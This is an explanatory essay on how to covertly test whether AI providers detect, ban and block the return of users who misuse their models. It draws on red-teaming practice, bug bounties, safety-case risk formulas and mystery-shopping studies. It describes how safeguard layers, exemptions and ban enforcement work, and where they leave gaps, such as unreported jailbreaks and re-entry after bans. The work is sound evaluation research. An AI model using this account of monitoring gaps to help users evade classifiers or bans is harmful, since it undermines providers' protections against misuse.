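# Covert Testing of AI Providers' Misuse Enforcement

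## What do ordinary red teams leave untested?

Companies that sell access to large AI models forbid some uses, such as writing malware or planning a biological attack. Each provider's enforcement system includes everything it uses to act on misuse: sign-up checks, automated monitoring, human review, bans, detection of banned users who return, and repairs to the weaknesses that misuse exposes.

Providers commonly test their defences by red teaming, in which people play the attacker and try to get forbidden output from a model. A sanctioned red team works with the provider's knowledge and permission, so the provider can often recognise its accounts and may exempt them from bans. Tests from an exempted account are good for measuring how well the model refuses, but they give almost no information on whether the provider would have noticed and removed a stranger who sent the same messages.

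A covert test addresses that question. The staff and systems under test get no warning of it, much as shop staff don't know which customer is a mystery shopper. A live-fire test runs on the service that real customers use, with its real safeguards on, whether or not the provider knows who the testers are. A researcher who registers with the provider and then attacks the public product is therefore running a live-fire test, but not a covert one.

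### One attempt at misuse, from sign-up to repair

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer's defences in enough detail to follow a single misuse attempt through them. The attacker in its example is a novice acting alone, with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend.

The novice first needs an account. The hypothetical developer runs know-your-customer checks, which tie the account to a real identity, for instance through the US government's sign-in service login.gov. If the service is paid, the developer also gets a payment method. Much of the benefit of these checks comes after a ban, because a person whose identity is on file will have trouble opening a new account and will probably attract suspicion by trying.

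Next, the novice makes the request. The developer has trained the model to refuse harmful requests, so the novice looks for a jailbreak, a way of wording the input that gets round the training. Classifiers, separate models that sort text into harmful and harmless, check both the request and the answer. They block the harmful text they detect and log the incident. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs such classifiers in real time and then applies more powerful ones offline to find jailbreaks.

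The later stages depend on those records. In Clymer and colleagues' scheme, repeated suspicious requests lead to a temporary suspension, and further ones lead to a warning and then a ban. A human reviews the worst incidents and reports the user to the authorities. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes similar steps for ChatGPT. The company investigates cases more deeply when there are signs of serious real-world harm, and notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others. OpenAI may also disable the account, ban the same person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones, according to The AI Brief's repost of the text.

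A banned novice who tries again faces the sign-up checks a second time, and the provider can now compare the new sign-up with its records of the banned account. Meanwhile, the developer fixes the vulnerability. In the hypothetical scheme, the developer retrains the model and classifiers every 24 hours on jailbreaks that its output classifiers caught, that someone posted online, or that a researcher submitted for a reward. Anthropic also works with threat-intelligence firms to find jailbreaks that could work across many requests.

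### What happens to the testers' accounts

OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models through one account, has the clearest documented policy of exempting red teamers from enforcement. Its *Red Teaming* page requires prior approval for any attempt to make a model break its terms of service. Approval generally takes five business days, and it allows OpenRouter to coordinate with the model providers and keep the tester's account from being flagged. Testers who go ahead without it risk a ban from the provider or from the whole platform. Only these unapproved testers are likely to encounter the enforcement that ordinary users face.

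Government testers get special access as well as an exemption. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a state body that evaluates advanced models, unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models with certain guardrails removed. It also agreed to "selective disabling of certain mitigations and enforcement during testing" so that the institute could test one component at a time.

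Anthropic's terms make testers recognisable but don't say whether they can be banned. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak (one that works across a wide range of requests). Accepted researchers sign a non-disclosure agreement and must open their accounts with an email alias from HackerOne, the company that hosts the programme. They then attack a free copy of the latest model with the live classifiers attached. One stated aim is to test whether Anthropic's monitoring can detect vulnerabilities, so the programme covers detection as well as refusal. But anyone at Anthropic who looks at a flagged account can see from the email address that it belongs to a tester. Anthropic applies the same email rule in its separate bounty for ordinary security flaws. Researchers outside these programmes have few alternatives, since Anthropic's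 *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes red teaming and adversarial testing of models.

OpenAI's bounties cover some of what ordinary red teams leave untested. In March OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty that accepts reports on ways of evading account restrictions, suspensions and bans, so testers have permission to examine the stage of enforcement that exemptions usually remove. The programme excludes jailbreaks. Those for biological harm belong to a private programme, which OpenAI (2026) made permanent in July, and whose members sign a non-disclosure agreement and move to a separate platform. Testers in an earlier round, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, had to get answers to five biological questions with one prompt and without triggering moderation, so the test included the automated monitor. Neither programme follows one person from a jailbreak to a ban and then to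 a second account. Bounties also yield reports of individual flaws, which can't establish what share of violators the provider catches.

| Stage | What a sanctioned red team can learn | What it misses if its accounts are known or exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up and payment | Very little, since testers apply by name and receive an invitation | Whether the checks stop or mark a suspicious stranger |
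| Refusal | How much effort a jailbreak takes | Little |
| Live classifiers | How much effort evasion takes, if the provider leaves them on | Little, unless the provider switches them off |
| Later review | Whether offline classifiers flag the traffic, if the provider shares the result | Whether a reviewer who knows nothing of the test picks out the case, and how soon |
| Ban | That a ban would have followed under the provider's rule | Whether and when the account loses access |
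| Return | How hard the identity checks are to get round, if a separate team tests them | Whether the provider links the new account to the old one |
| Fix | How fast the developer repairs a jailbreak that a tester reported | Whether the developer notices a jailbreak that nobody reports |

### The case for exempting testers

Testers themselves have asked for protection. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) urged AI companies to protect good-faith safety researchers' accounts from moderation and suspension, because fear of losing access was discouraging their work. Exempting these accounts also spares the provider's reviewers from investigating people who pose no danger, so they can spend more time on real cases.

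Bans also make it harder to measure the safeguards that act before them. As Clymer and colleagues point out, red teamers who constantly lose their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks, and the results become more volatile. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives a more general case for testing components separately and combining the results, because testing every safeguard at once is often impractical. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government red teams worked more effectively when they had deeper access to the company's systems, which an outsider with an ordinary account would not have.

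These are good reasons to run exempted tests, and a provider that stopped running them would learn less about its model. But they are weaker reasons to run only exempted tests.

Exemptions also create a risk, because one setting can disable several safeguards at once. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a flag, meant for internal use only, that switched off the classifiers that block dangerous biological content for roughly 50,000 people. The flag also switched off logging, so no traffic carrying it was reviewed. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted these people, and Anthropic judged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of those vendors.

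### Where a safety case relies on bans

If a developer's risk estimate assumes no benefit from bans, exempting testers from them errs on the side of caution, because it makes the service look easier to abuse than it is. In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) criticize academic work for this, arguing that an attack that needs unlimited queries is unrealistic when the provider can ban the user and patch the model. They want red teams to test the whole system, including user monitoring. The estimate becomes unreliable when a developer lowers it to account for bans without having observed their effect.

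Clymer and colleagues show where the addition happens. Their paper sketches a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy, and it rests on an estimate of expected harm:

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to invest, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. Safeguards enter the formula as delay:

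p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

The subscripts mark the model with and without safeguards. An attacker with the unprotected model makes Q requests per unit of time, so r requests take time r/Q. With safeguards on, the attacker must spend additional time E(r) on evasion to reach the same chance of success. The larger E(r) is, the more attackers give up before reaching that point, and the lower the risk.

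Bans affect E(r) indirectly. In the main evaluation, the developer tells testers when they would have lost access and adds a time penalty to their score instead of banning their accounts. A separate "ban evaluation" determines the size of the penalty. In it, another red team looks for ways around the identity checks, and experts adjust the result to account for illegal methods that testers cannot try.

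Suppose a tester spends 40 hours on jailbreaks and receives five notices that they would have been banned, and the ban evaluation counts each ban as 30 hours. E(r) is then 40 + 5 × 30 = 190 hours. If the live service would have issued only one of those bans, the true figure is 40 + 30 = 70 hours, and the evaluation would not reveal the error.

The written argument has the same gap. It claims that the safeguards in the evaluation are a conservative stand-in for those in deployment, but this claim expressly excludes account bans. It also claims that the developer has conservatively estimated how much time attackers lose to bans. The evidence for that second claim, a competent red team in the ban evaluation and the experts' adjustment, bears on how much time an attacker loses to each ban but not on how often the live system imposes one. If bans follow automatically from logged incidents, a careful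 developer could estimate that frequency fairly accurately by applying the same rule to its testers' traffic. The estimate becomes less reliable the more a ban depends on busy reviewers.

A sanctioned test therefore cannot measure how likely the provider is to detect and ban an account it has no reason to recognise, or the time to ban, from an account's first violation to its loss of access. It also does not measure the re-entry rate, the share of banned users who regain working access within a stated period, because the ban evaluation estimates what it takes to return without observing whether real attempts succeed.

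Repairs raise a similar problem. In the evaluation, the developer patches every 24 hours or after a tester has obtained three answers, whichever comes first. The developer can count the answers because testers submit them for grading. Real attackers don't, so a jailbreak that stays private and evades the classifiers may go unrepaired. In the safety case, the developer also promises a correction within one month of identifying a rising risk. In the paper's example simulation, risk takes three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appears, which leaves time for a month of repair only if someone notices the risk early enough.

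Clymer and colleagues call their risk model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and their developer is hypothetical. But real policies also require this kind of evidence. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), has the company identify a way to measure each safeguard's efficacy and set a threshold for it. If bans count as safeguards, OpenAI would need to measure their efficacy too.

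UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in 2025, recommends that developers state what their safeguards must achieve, list them, gather evidence, plan regular reassessment and then judge whether all this is sufficient. It distinguishes system safeguards, which act on people who already have access, from access safeguards, which keep attackers out, and maintenance safeguards, which keep the others effective over time. An exempted red team gives good evidence on system safeguards. It gives very little on access safeguards, which include bans and the detection of returning users, and on maintenance safeguards it shows only how the developer handles problems that testers report. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, found the same imbalance in practice. Its *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* reports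 that current evaluations largely concern model-level safeguards and do not cover access controls or monitoring after release.

No AI developer appears to have published an unannounced test of its own enforcement system. OpenAI comes closest. ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* quotes the company on red teamers whose job is "to try to bypass all of our defenses by working end-to-end". This work could include testing bans and whether banned users can return, but OpenAI doesn't specify in its statement whether the reviewers on duty know that a test is under way.

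## How do mystery shopping and paired testing measure enforcement?

Governments and social scientists have used unannounced tests for decades to check whether organisations follow rules. Most of these tests use one of two designs. In mystery shopping, a tester poses as an ordinary customer and records how the organisation treats a scripted request. In paired testing, two matched testers who differ in one trait make the same request, so researchers can attribute a difference in treatment to that trait.

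Mystery shopping measures a failure rate, such as the share of shops that sell cigarettes to a teenager. Paired testing measures the effect of a trait on treatment, such as how many fewer flats a letting agent shows to a Black applicant than to an equally qualified white one. An AI provider can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If it banned every new customer, it would get a perfect score from mystery shoppers posing as criminals, but a paired test would show that suspicious behaviour had no effect, because the provider would ban harmless customers just as often.

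### Steps in the two designs

A mystery shop begins with a rule and a list of organisations that must follow it. Researchers draw a random sample from the list, or approach every organisation on it. They script what the shopper asks for, what they reveal and how they answer likely questions. The right response has to be clear in advance, since a refusal rate means little if an employee could reasonably accept or refuse.

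Shoppers record each visit on a standard form, and coders sort the records into outcomes the researchers defined before the test. With f failures in n independent visits, the estimated failure rate is p = f/n and its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Thirty failures in 100 visits give a rate of 30%, with a 95% margin of error of about 9 percentage points. This estimate applies to the script tested, and a more or less obvious violation could produce a very different rate.

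Paired testing adds a matched comparison. Researchers give the same story to two testers who differ in one trait but are otherwise alike in every respect that might affect the outcome. The researchers should randomly choose who goes first, because a flat that is free in the morning may be gone by the afternoon. The testers record their treatment separately. Ideally, the people who code the records don't know which tester each one describes, since someone who expects discrimination may mistake a curt reply for a hostile one.

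Researchers can also use random assignment instead of matching. They send each organisation one randomly chosen version of the request, then compare average results between the large groups that received each version. This requires more organisations than pairing does, but no organisation receives two oddly similar requests in the same week.

### Anonymous companies and bank accounts

A shell company has no real business but can hold bank accounts and property, which makes it useful for hiding money. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, wants authorities to be able to trace every company to its real owner. In practice, that depends on whether the firms that set up companies ask customers for proof of identity.

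The political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games*, tested whether those firms ask. They sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries under the names of 21 invented consultants. Each email asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the consultant would need. The low-risk version came from a consultant in a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway. In the corruption version, the consultant worked on government procurement in a country with a reputation for corruption. In the terrorism version, he was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Other versions cited the FATF rule, mentioned penalties or offered extra money for confidentiality. The researchers assigned the versions to firms at random. Two coders classified each reply using a written manual, and a senior researcher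 settled their disagreements.

Of the firms that replied, 48% didn't ask for proper identification and 22% asked for none. Including firms that didn't reply, 8.4% of approaches in the international sample led to an offer of an untraceable company. Findley and colleagues convert this rate into a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of firms a customer must approach to get such an offer. It is one divided by the rate, or about 12 here. At the same rate, half of all customers would succeed within eight attempts. A failure rate that looks low therefore offers little protection if violators can try again elsewhere.

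The effect of risk comes from comparing the versions. In the international sample, firms responded as follows:

| Customer profile | Emails | No reply | Refusal | Certified ID demanded | Weaker ID demanded | No ID demanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 1,118 | 44.9% | 11.1% | 18.9% | 16.5% | 8.7% |
| Corruption | 429 | 53.6% | 8.4% | 15.2% | 14.0% | 8.9% |
| Terrorism | 425 | 58.1% | 10.1% | 15.3% | 11.1% | 5.4% |

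The corruption profile barely changed how often firms waived identification, while the terrorism profile reduced the rate by about 3 percentage points. FATF guidance calls for extra scrutiny of customers who fit the corruption profile, but firms demanded certified documents from them less often than from low-risk customers. That difference has a p-value of about 0.09 on the raw counts, so it could plausibly be due to chance.

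Firms that don't reply complicate these comparisons. A firm that ignores a suspicious email may be quietly screening its customers, or it may never answer foreigners. The researchers later sent an innocuous question to the firms that hadn't replied, and 91% of the international ones ignored that too, so most of the silence had nothing to do with risk. Some of it did, because silence was 13 percentage points more common for the terrorism profile than for the low-risk one. Leaving out the silent firms would not solve the problem, because the firms that answer a suspicious stranger are a different group from those that answer an ordinary customer, so the comparison would no longer be random.

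The terrorism profile also combines nationality, residence and employer, so the experiment can't separate a reaction to risk from prejudice against the customer's origin or religion.

One of the best-known results compares failure rates across groups of firms rather than measuring the effect of an assigned trait. A customer would have to approach about 25 firms in tax havens to get an untraceable company, but fewer than 8 in the rich countries of the OECD. Averages can also hide differences in how firms react. Findley, Nielson and Sharman's *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (2014) found that citing international law had no significant effect overall, but Allred, Findley and colleagues' *Anonymous shell companies* reports that firms in tax havens did respond to it.

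*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compares the first round with a repeat in 2020 and 2021. The share of all approaches that led to an offer without identification rose from 8.7% to 10%, and the share that met the full standard fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, even though many governments had tightened their rules between the rounds. The researchers treat the comparison as tentative because the second search for firms was more thorough and the industry had changed. A repeated mystery shop measures progress reliably only if each round samples comparable organisations.

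*Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021) extended the method to banks. This time the researchers registered real companies in places with different reputations, including New Zealand, the Seychelles and Bangladesh, and asked roughly 5,000 banks for accounts. The emails contained only true statements, partly because lying to a bank in writing can be a crime, but did not mention the research. Banks answered 3,532 of 15,563 approaches, or 22.7%.

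Beforehand, 116 scholars predicted that banks would react strongly to risk. Banks refused or ignored customers linked to terrorism risk more often, but they didn't check those customers' identities more closely. Stating a turnover of $30 million instead of $500,000 made no significant difference. In a later summary, *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) conclude that banks distinguished only marginally, if at all, between high-risk and low-risk companies.

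The banks' replies were harder to code than a simple yes or no. About a third of the banks that asked for documents didn't say that the documents had to identify the company's real owner, according to *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), an article from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists. An assistant's passport would apparently have satisfied these banks. The researchers sent follow-up questions when the owner's role was unclear, and counted a bank as non-compliant only if it still didn't ask for the owner's identification.

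### Two decades of tobacco checks

The federal Synar regulation requires US states to carry out unannounced inspections of a random sample of tobacco retailers every year. A minor tries to buy tobacco, and the state records whether the shop sells it. A state that doesn't meet the requirements can lose 40% of a federal grant for preventing and treating substance abuse.

In 1997, shops sold to the minor in 40.1% of checks, according to *FFY 2013 Youth Tobacco Sales*, a report by SAMHSA, the federal agency that compiles the results. This failure rate fell to 20.0% in 2000, 9.9% in 2008 and 8.5% in 2011. Nearly half of the drop came in the first year, when the rate fell to 25.4%. The rate stopped falling after 2011. It was 9.8% in 2014, according to *FFY 2014 Youth Tobacco Sales*, and 9.6% in 2018.

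SAMHSA's *Evidence of the Synar Program's Success* credits the programme with reducing young people's access to tobacco in shops. That is plausible, but every state took part, so there is no untested group for comparison. This makes it impossible to separate the effect of the checks from that of the penalties behind them, or from changes in the law and in attitudes to smoking, using the national figures alone. Some shops may also have learned to recognise the testers.

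A single state's rate can vary widely from year to year. North Dakota's fell from 17.9% in 2015 to 3.5% in 2016, then rose from 5.7% in 2020 to 14.9% in 2021, and was 16.6% in 2024. North Dakota HHS reports these figures in its *Annual Synar Report FFY 2025*, which describes the survey as a check on compliance, not an enforcement activity. Such swings could come from real changes in shopkeepers' behaviour or from sampling error. An organisation that tracks its own enforcement this way needs enough checks in each round to tell the two apart.

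### Housing tests and the net difference

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has commissioned national paired tests of the housing market about once a decade since the late 1970s. *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012* (Turner, Santos and colleagues, 2013) covers the fourth round, which included more than 8,000 tests in 28 metropolitan areas. In each test, a white tester and a Black, Hispanic or Asian tester of the same gender and a similar age asked about a randomly chosen advertised home. Both presented made-up finances that clearly qualified them for it. Each tester then independently recorded how the agent treated them, including every home the agent mentioned or showed.

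Agents rarely denied minority renters an appointment that white renters could get. But they mentioned 11.4% fewer available homes to Black renters than to their white partners, 12.5% fewer to Hispanic renters and 9.8% fewer to Asian renters. The gaps were larger for Black and Asian buyers, at 17.0% and 15.5%, but the gap for Hispanic buyers was not statistically significant. A study that recorded only whether testers got an appointment would have found almost no discrimination against renters. Similarly, a test of AI enforcement that recorded only bans would miss warnings, delays and extra checks.

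The researchers also checked whether agents could have noticed the trait under test. Three coders guessed each tester's ethnicity from a name and a voice recording, and three others also saw a photograph. Testers whose ethnicity was easy to identify faced more discrimination than those the coders thought were white. Without such a check, equal treatment might just mean that the agent didn't notice the difference.

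Turner and colleagues distinguish gross from net measures of discrimination. The gross measure is the share of pairs in which the agent favoured the white tester. It overstates systematic discrimination because it includes accidents, such as an agent forgetting a flat or being in a hurry, which can affect either tester. The net measure subtracts the share of pairs in which the agent favoured the minority tester, so accidents cancel out if they affect both testers equally. It can understate discrimination, since some agents may favour minority testers for systematic reasons and the subtraction includes those cases too.

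Paired housing tests also cover only the early enquiries, not the final decision or contract, because testers cannot legally put false information in a rental or loan application, as HUD notes. The tests probably underestimate discrimination as well, because the testers have strong finances and earlier research found more discrimination against applicants with marginal qualifications.

### A worked example with 100 pairs of accounts

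The same arithmetic applies to an AI provider. Suppose researchers open 100 pairs of accounts and send suspicious requests from one account in each pair and harmless requests from the other. The provider restricts only the suspicious account in 22 pairs, restricts only the harmless account in 6, and treats both accounts alike in the remaining 72.

The net effect of suspicious behaviour is (22 − 6)/100, or 16 percentage points. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, checks whether chance could explain it. The test uses only the 28 pairs in which treatment differed. If suspicious behaviour had no effect, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and the expected split would be 14 to 14. With b = 22 and c = 6, the test statistic is

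z = (b − c)/√(b + c) = 16/√28 ≈ 3.0

A split at least this uneven would arise by chance in about one in 400 tests by this approximation, or one in 270 by an exact calculation. Suspicious behaviour therefore almost certainly matters to this provider. The size of the net effect is less certain, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 26 points.

In the 6 reversed pairs, the provider restricted a customer who had done nothing wrong and left the suspicious one alone. If these were random errors, roughly 6 of the 22 restrictions in the other direction probably were too, and subtracting 6 from 22 corrects for them. But the reversed pairs might share a cause, such as a filter that reacts to ordinary biology homework, so researchers should read each of the 6 cases before treating them as noise.

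The 6 also may not account for all the wrongful restrictions, because the provider may have restricted both accounts in some of the 72 remaining pairs. If it restricted both in none of them, it restricted 22% of the suspicious accounts and 6% of the harmless ones. If it restricted both in 30, the figures are 52% and 36%. The net effect is 16 points in both cases, but in the second the provider catches more than twice as many violators and wrongly restricts six times as many innocent customers. A useful report would therefore give both rates alongside the net effect.

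### Heckman's objection

The economist James Heckman objected that a paired test can mislead when testers differ in ways the design doesn't control. Researchers match the traits they think of, but a landlord or employer may react to others, such as confidence or tone of voice. Testers who know the study's purpose may also unintentionally behave a little differently.

Better matching doesn't fully answer this objection, because the problem remains if uncontrolled traits vary more in one group than in the other, even if their averages are equal. Suppose a bank clerk turns away anyone whose apparent risk exceeds 2 on some scale. The script puts the average tester at 0, and uncontrolled traits add normally distributed variation, with a standard deviation of 1 in group A and 2 in group B. The clerk then turns away about 2% of group A and 16% of group B, although she applies the same limit to everyone.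 If the script puts the average at 4, she turns away about 98% of group A and 84% of group B, and the apparent bias reverses.

Many researchers have responded by replacing live testers with written applications. A letter has no accent or manner, and researchers can change a single name or fact at random and keep the rest of the text identical. Findley and colleagues used email in the bank study partly for this reason and partly because it left a complete record for the coders. Written applications handle differences between testers better than they handle unequal variation, because readers can still guess at what an application leaves out.

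Randomised scripts help with that remaining problem. If an effect keeps its direction and rough size in both strong and weak applications, unequal variation is a less likely explanation. Researchers can vary scripts this way on a large scale. In the bank study, each email could include or omit any of five statements, which gave 32 combinations.

Heckman's objection is also weaker when the trait under test is misconduct. In a housing test, it matters whether an agent dislikes a group or merely assumes something about its members. But a provider's enforcement staff are meant to infer risk from suspicious requests, so that inference is part of the effect researchers want to measure. Uncontrolled differences between the test accounts can still distort the result.

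### When the gatekeeper is software

Written applications work well when the recipient has little information besides the text. An automated enforcement system may also use information about the device, network connection, payment details and the account's past activity. Researchers can't match two accounts on signals they don't know the provider collects. Instead, they can prepare both accounts the same way before randomly choosing which one will send the suspicious requests, so that hidden differences don't bias the comparison on average.

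Keeping the tests independent of one another is harder. Findley and colleagues waited at least three months before approaching the same firm again, so that staff would be less likely to connect the two approaches. A provider's stored records don't fade as staff memories do. If the provider's system links two test accounts, it may extend a ban on the suspicious account to the harmless one. The researchers would then count a wrongful restriction that their own test had caused, and the net effect would shrink because both accounts had lost access.

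Sample size also has a different meaning for AI services, because 100 pairs of accounts on one service all face the same system, whereas a test of 5,000 banks covers thousands of separate gatekeepers. If a fixed rule decides the outcome, repeating one script 100 times may provide little more information than using it once. Researchers need to vary the requests, but their results still apply only to that provider.

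The system may also change during the test. If the provider retrains its classifiers daily, as Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer does, the first pairs could alter the safeguards that later pairs encounter. Running both accounts of a pair at the same time keeps the comparison fair, but the overall failure rate still averages several versions of the system.

Finally, new test accounts lack the history of established ones. Sock-puppet studies of social media, in which researchers run accounts with invented identities, have the same limitation. A provider may restrict a week-old account for behaviour it would tolerate from a customer of three years, so a test that uses only new accounts could overstate how well the provider catches misuse by long-standing customers.

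## How would a covert test of an AI provider be designed?

A covert test starts with a claim that could turn out to be false. UK AISI recommends turning each line of a usage policy into a requirement for the safeguards, and specifying the attackers and assumptions each requirement is based on. For example, a rule against users carrying out cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent such attacks. An enforcement test also needs a deadline and a target rate.

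A provider that forbids fraud might believe that accounts that repeatedly request scam material lose access within a week. A testable version of this belief is that at least 80% of accounts that ask for scam messages on three or more days lose access within seven days of the first clear request. The plan also has to define losing access. In this example, only a block of at least 14 days counts, and researchers record shorter suspensions separately.

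The example assumes the provider commissioned the test. A white cell, the few people who know about the test and can stop it, lets the researchers see the provider's records afterwards. Outsiders could use much of the same plan, but they would see only what a customer sees, such as refusals, warnings and lockouts.

### The persona and the script

The persona is the kind of customer each account imitates. Here it is a novice fraudster with one account, a small budget and no technical skill, who makes no effort to hide what he wants. This makes the test easy for the provider, so failing it would be a bad sign, but passing it would reveal little about how the provider handles careful criminals.

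Researchers write the permitted requests in advance. Each one clearly breaks the policy but produces nothing of real use. The scam messages claim to come from an invented bank, and the operators (the people who run the accounts) never send them.

In Clymer and colleagues' proposal, red teamers can attempt requests in any order, and contractors earn a bonus for getting more answers. This suits an evaluation meant to estimate an upper limit on risk. A covert test instead estimates how the provider treats a typical violator, so its testers earn a flat wage and make scripted requests in the order a real fraudster might. In both designs, the testers should have no financial stake in the provider.

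The script below counts days from the first clear violation and allows up to three requests a day from day 0. The numbers are illustrative.

| Day | Violating account | Matched harmless account |
|---|---|---|
| −28 to −3 | Everyday tasks, such as letters and travel plans | The same tasks |
| −2 to −1 | General questions about how scams work | The same questions |
| 0 | Asks for a scam message from the invented bank | Asks for a notice warning the bank's customers about scams |
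| 1 to 3 | Asks again each day, even after a refusal | Asks for more warnings at the same rate |
| 4 to 28 | Also states that the messages are for defrauding strangers | Continues asking for warnings |

The requests become more blatant so that researchers can see what triggers each response. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, includes interventions proportionate to the detected concern. A provider might therefore reasonably warn the account on day 0 and ban it on day 4, so researchers record both actions.

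The test runs for 28 days, although the claim concerns only seven, to distinguish a provider that bans late from one that never bans. Clymer and colleagues count something as a misuse attempt only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it, so a ban on day 10 could still interrupt a serious attempt even though it misses the seven-day target.

The plan also needs stopping rules. An account's script ends when the provider bans the account, apart from one later attempt to return. The whole test ends if it might harm a real person or if the white cell calls it off. Researchers shouldn't stop early because the results already look clear. Wang and colleagues give the extreme example of a red team that tries one jailbreak, succeeds, and reports a 100% failure rate. If the team also tries 99 jailbreaks that don't work, it reports 1%, though the model is equally vulnerable in both cases. Fixing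 the number of accounts and requests in advance prevents this distortion.

### Four parts of realism

Four weeks of everyday use before the violations give the provider a normal pattern to compare them with. Without that history, the test may overstate enforcement against established customers. It may also understate it if the provider's monitoring looks for sudden changes in behaviour, because a new account has no earlier behaviour to compare. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, deliberately used fresh accounts when they pressed four chatbots for harmful content. That was sensible for isolating the chatbots' safety features, but an enforcement test is meant to measure how a provider treats established customers.

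A covert test would use accounts paid for with real money. Billing details may help the provider connect a banned person to a new account, so a test without payment may make it look easier to return after a ban than it is. The provider also loses revenue when it bans a paying customer, so a test without payment may make the provider look more willing to ban people than it is. Free credits from the provider are a poor substitute because they can mark the account as a tester's.

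Many enforcement rules depend on repeated violations, so a test that stops at the first refusal may end before the provider would act. Such a test underestimates how often the provider bans users. It can also overestimate protection, because a refused request may succeed later. Steel and colleagues repeated their attacks up to three times for each combination of product, language, access route and goal. In 27% of the combinations, at least one attempt fully succeeded while another failed.

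Testers can also be too persistent. An account that sends hundreds of blunt requests an hour would make the monitoring look better than it is. The limit of three requests a day follows an example from Clymer and colleagues, in which experts judge that a novice wouldn't benefit from more than three answers a day.

**Return after a ban.** This part of the test checks whether banned users can return. Otherwise, a ban would count as a success even if the same person came back the next day. In the example, each banned operator tries once to return under their own name, without hiding their connection to the banned account. If the provider lets them back in, its bans do little to stop even a careless person. The result is only a minimum estimate of how often banned users could return, because someone who hides their identity might get through even if these operators are blocked.

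### Three groups of accounts

As in a paired test, the violating accounts need harmless ones matched to them by length of use, price, topic and message rate. Any ban on a harmless account counts as wrongful.

Meta AI's results in Steel and colleagues' audit show why this group is needed. Only 5% of attacks on it succeeded, which made it one of the most resistant products in the audit. But its filter blocked 87% of conversations, often at a harmless opening message, and sometimes locked the account for 24 hours. Steel and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't score wrongful blocks, so a product that blocked almost every conversation, harmless or not, could look very safe in their audit.

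A third group sends the violating requests from exempted accounts. The provider won't ban these accounts, so researchers compare the bans its rule would have imposed on them with the bans the provider imposed on the covert accounts. This in effect checks the assumption in Clymer and colleagues' main evaluation, where testers receive notices instead of bans.

Suppose the three groups produce these results within seven days:

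| Group | Accounts | Flagged | Ban due under the rule | Actually banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violating, covert | 60 | 46 | 44 | 24 |
| Harmless, covert | 60 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Violating, exempted | 60 | 50 | 48 | 0 |

The provider banned only 40% of the covert violators. The exempted accounts suggest that it meets its target, because its rule calls for a ban in 48 of those 60 cases, or 80%. The monitoring flagged similar numbers in both groups, so most of the shortfall arises between the flag and the ban, perhaps in a queue for human review. If the monitoring had flagged only 25 of the covert accounts, researchers would instead ask whether staff watch known testers more closely than ordinary customers.

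The provider wrongly banned 5% of the harmless accounts. Even if it had banned none, 60 independent accounts would be too few to rule out a wrongful-ban rate of nearly 5%. That rate would apply only to customers who ask about scams, but it could still affect many people on a large service.

### When one person runs several accounts

Accounts run by the same person aren't independent observations. They may share a writing style, working hours and equipment. The provider may connect them and ban them all at once, so ten bans could reflect a single detection. The provider might also ban the accounts because running several looks suspicious, in which case the test would overstate how well it detects the forbidden requests.

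A standard correction gives the effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of accounts, m is the number per operator, and ρ measures how similar outcomes are for accounts with the same operator, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (identical). If 12 operators run five accounts each and ρ is 0.3, the 60 accounts provide about as much information as 60/2.2 ≈ 27 independent ones. The margin of error on a ban rate of 40% grows from about 12 to 18 percentage points. The provider in the example would still clearly miss its 80% target, but a smaller shortfall might be indistinguishable from chance.

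The cleanest design gives each operator one account. If that costs too much, researchers should randomly assign each operator, with all of its accounts, to one of the three groups. They should do this just before day 0, after all the accounts have built up the same history. If an operator's accounts were split between groups, bans could spread from one group to another, or an exempted account could reveal the operator's covert ones.

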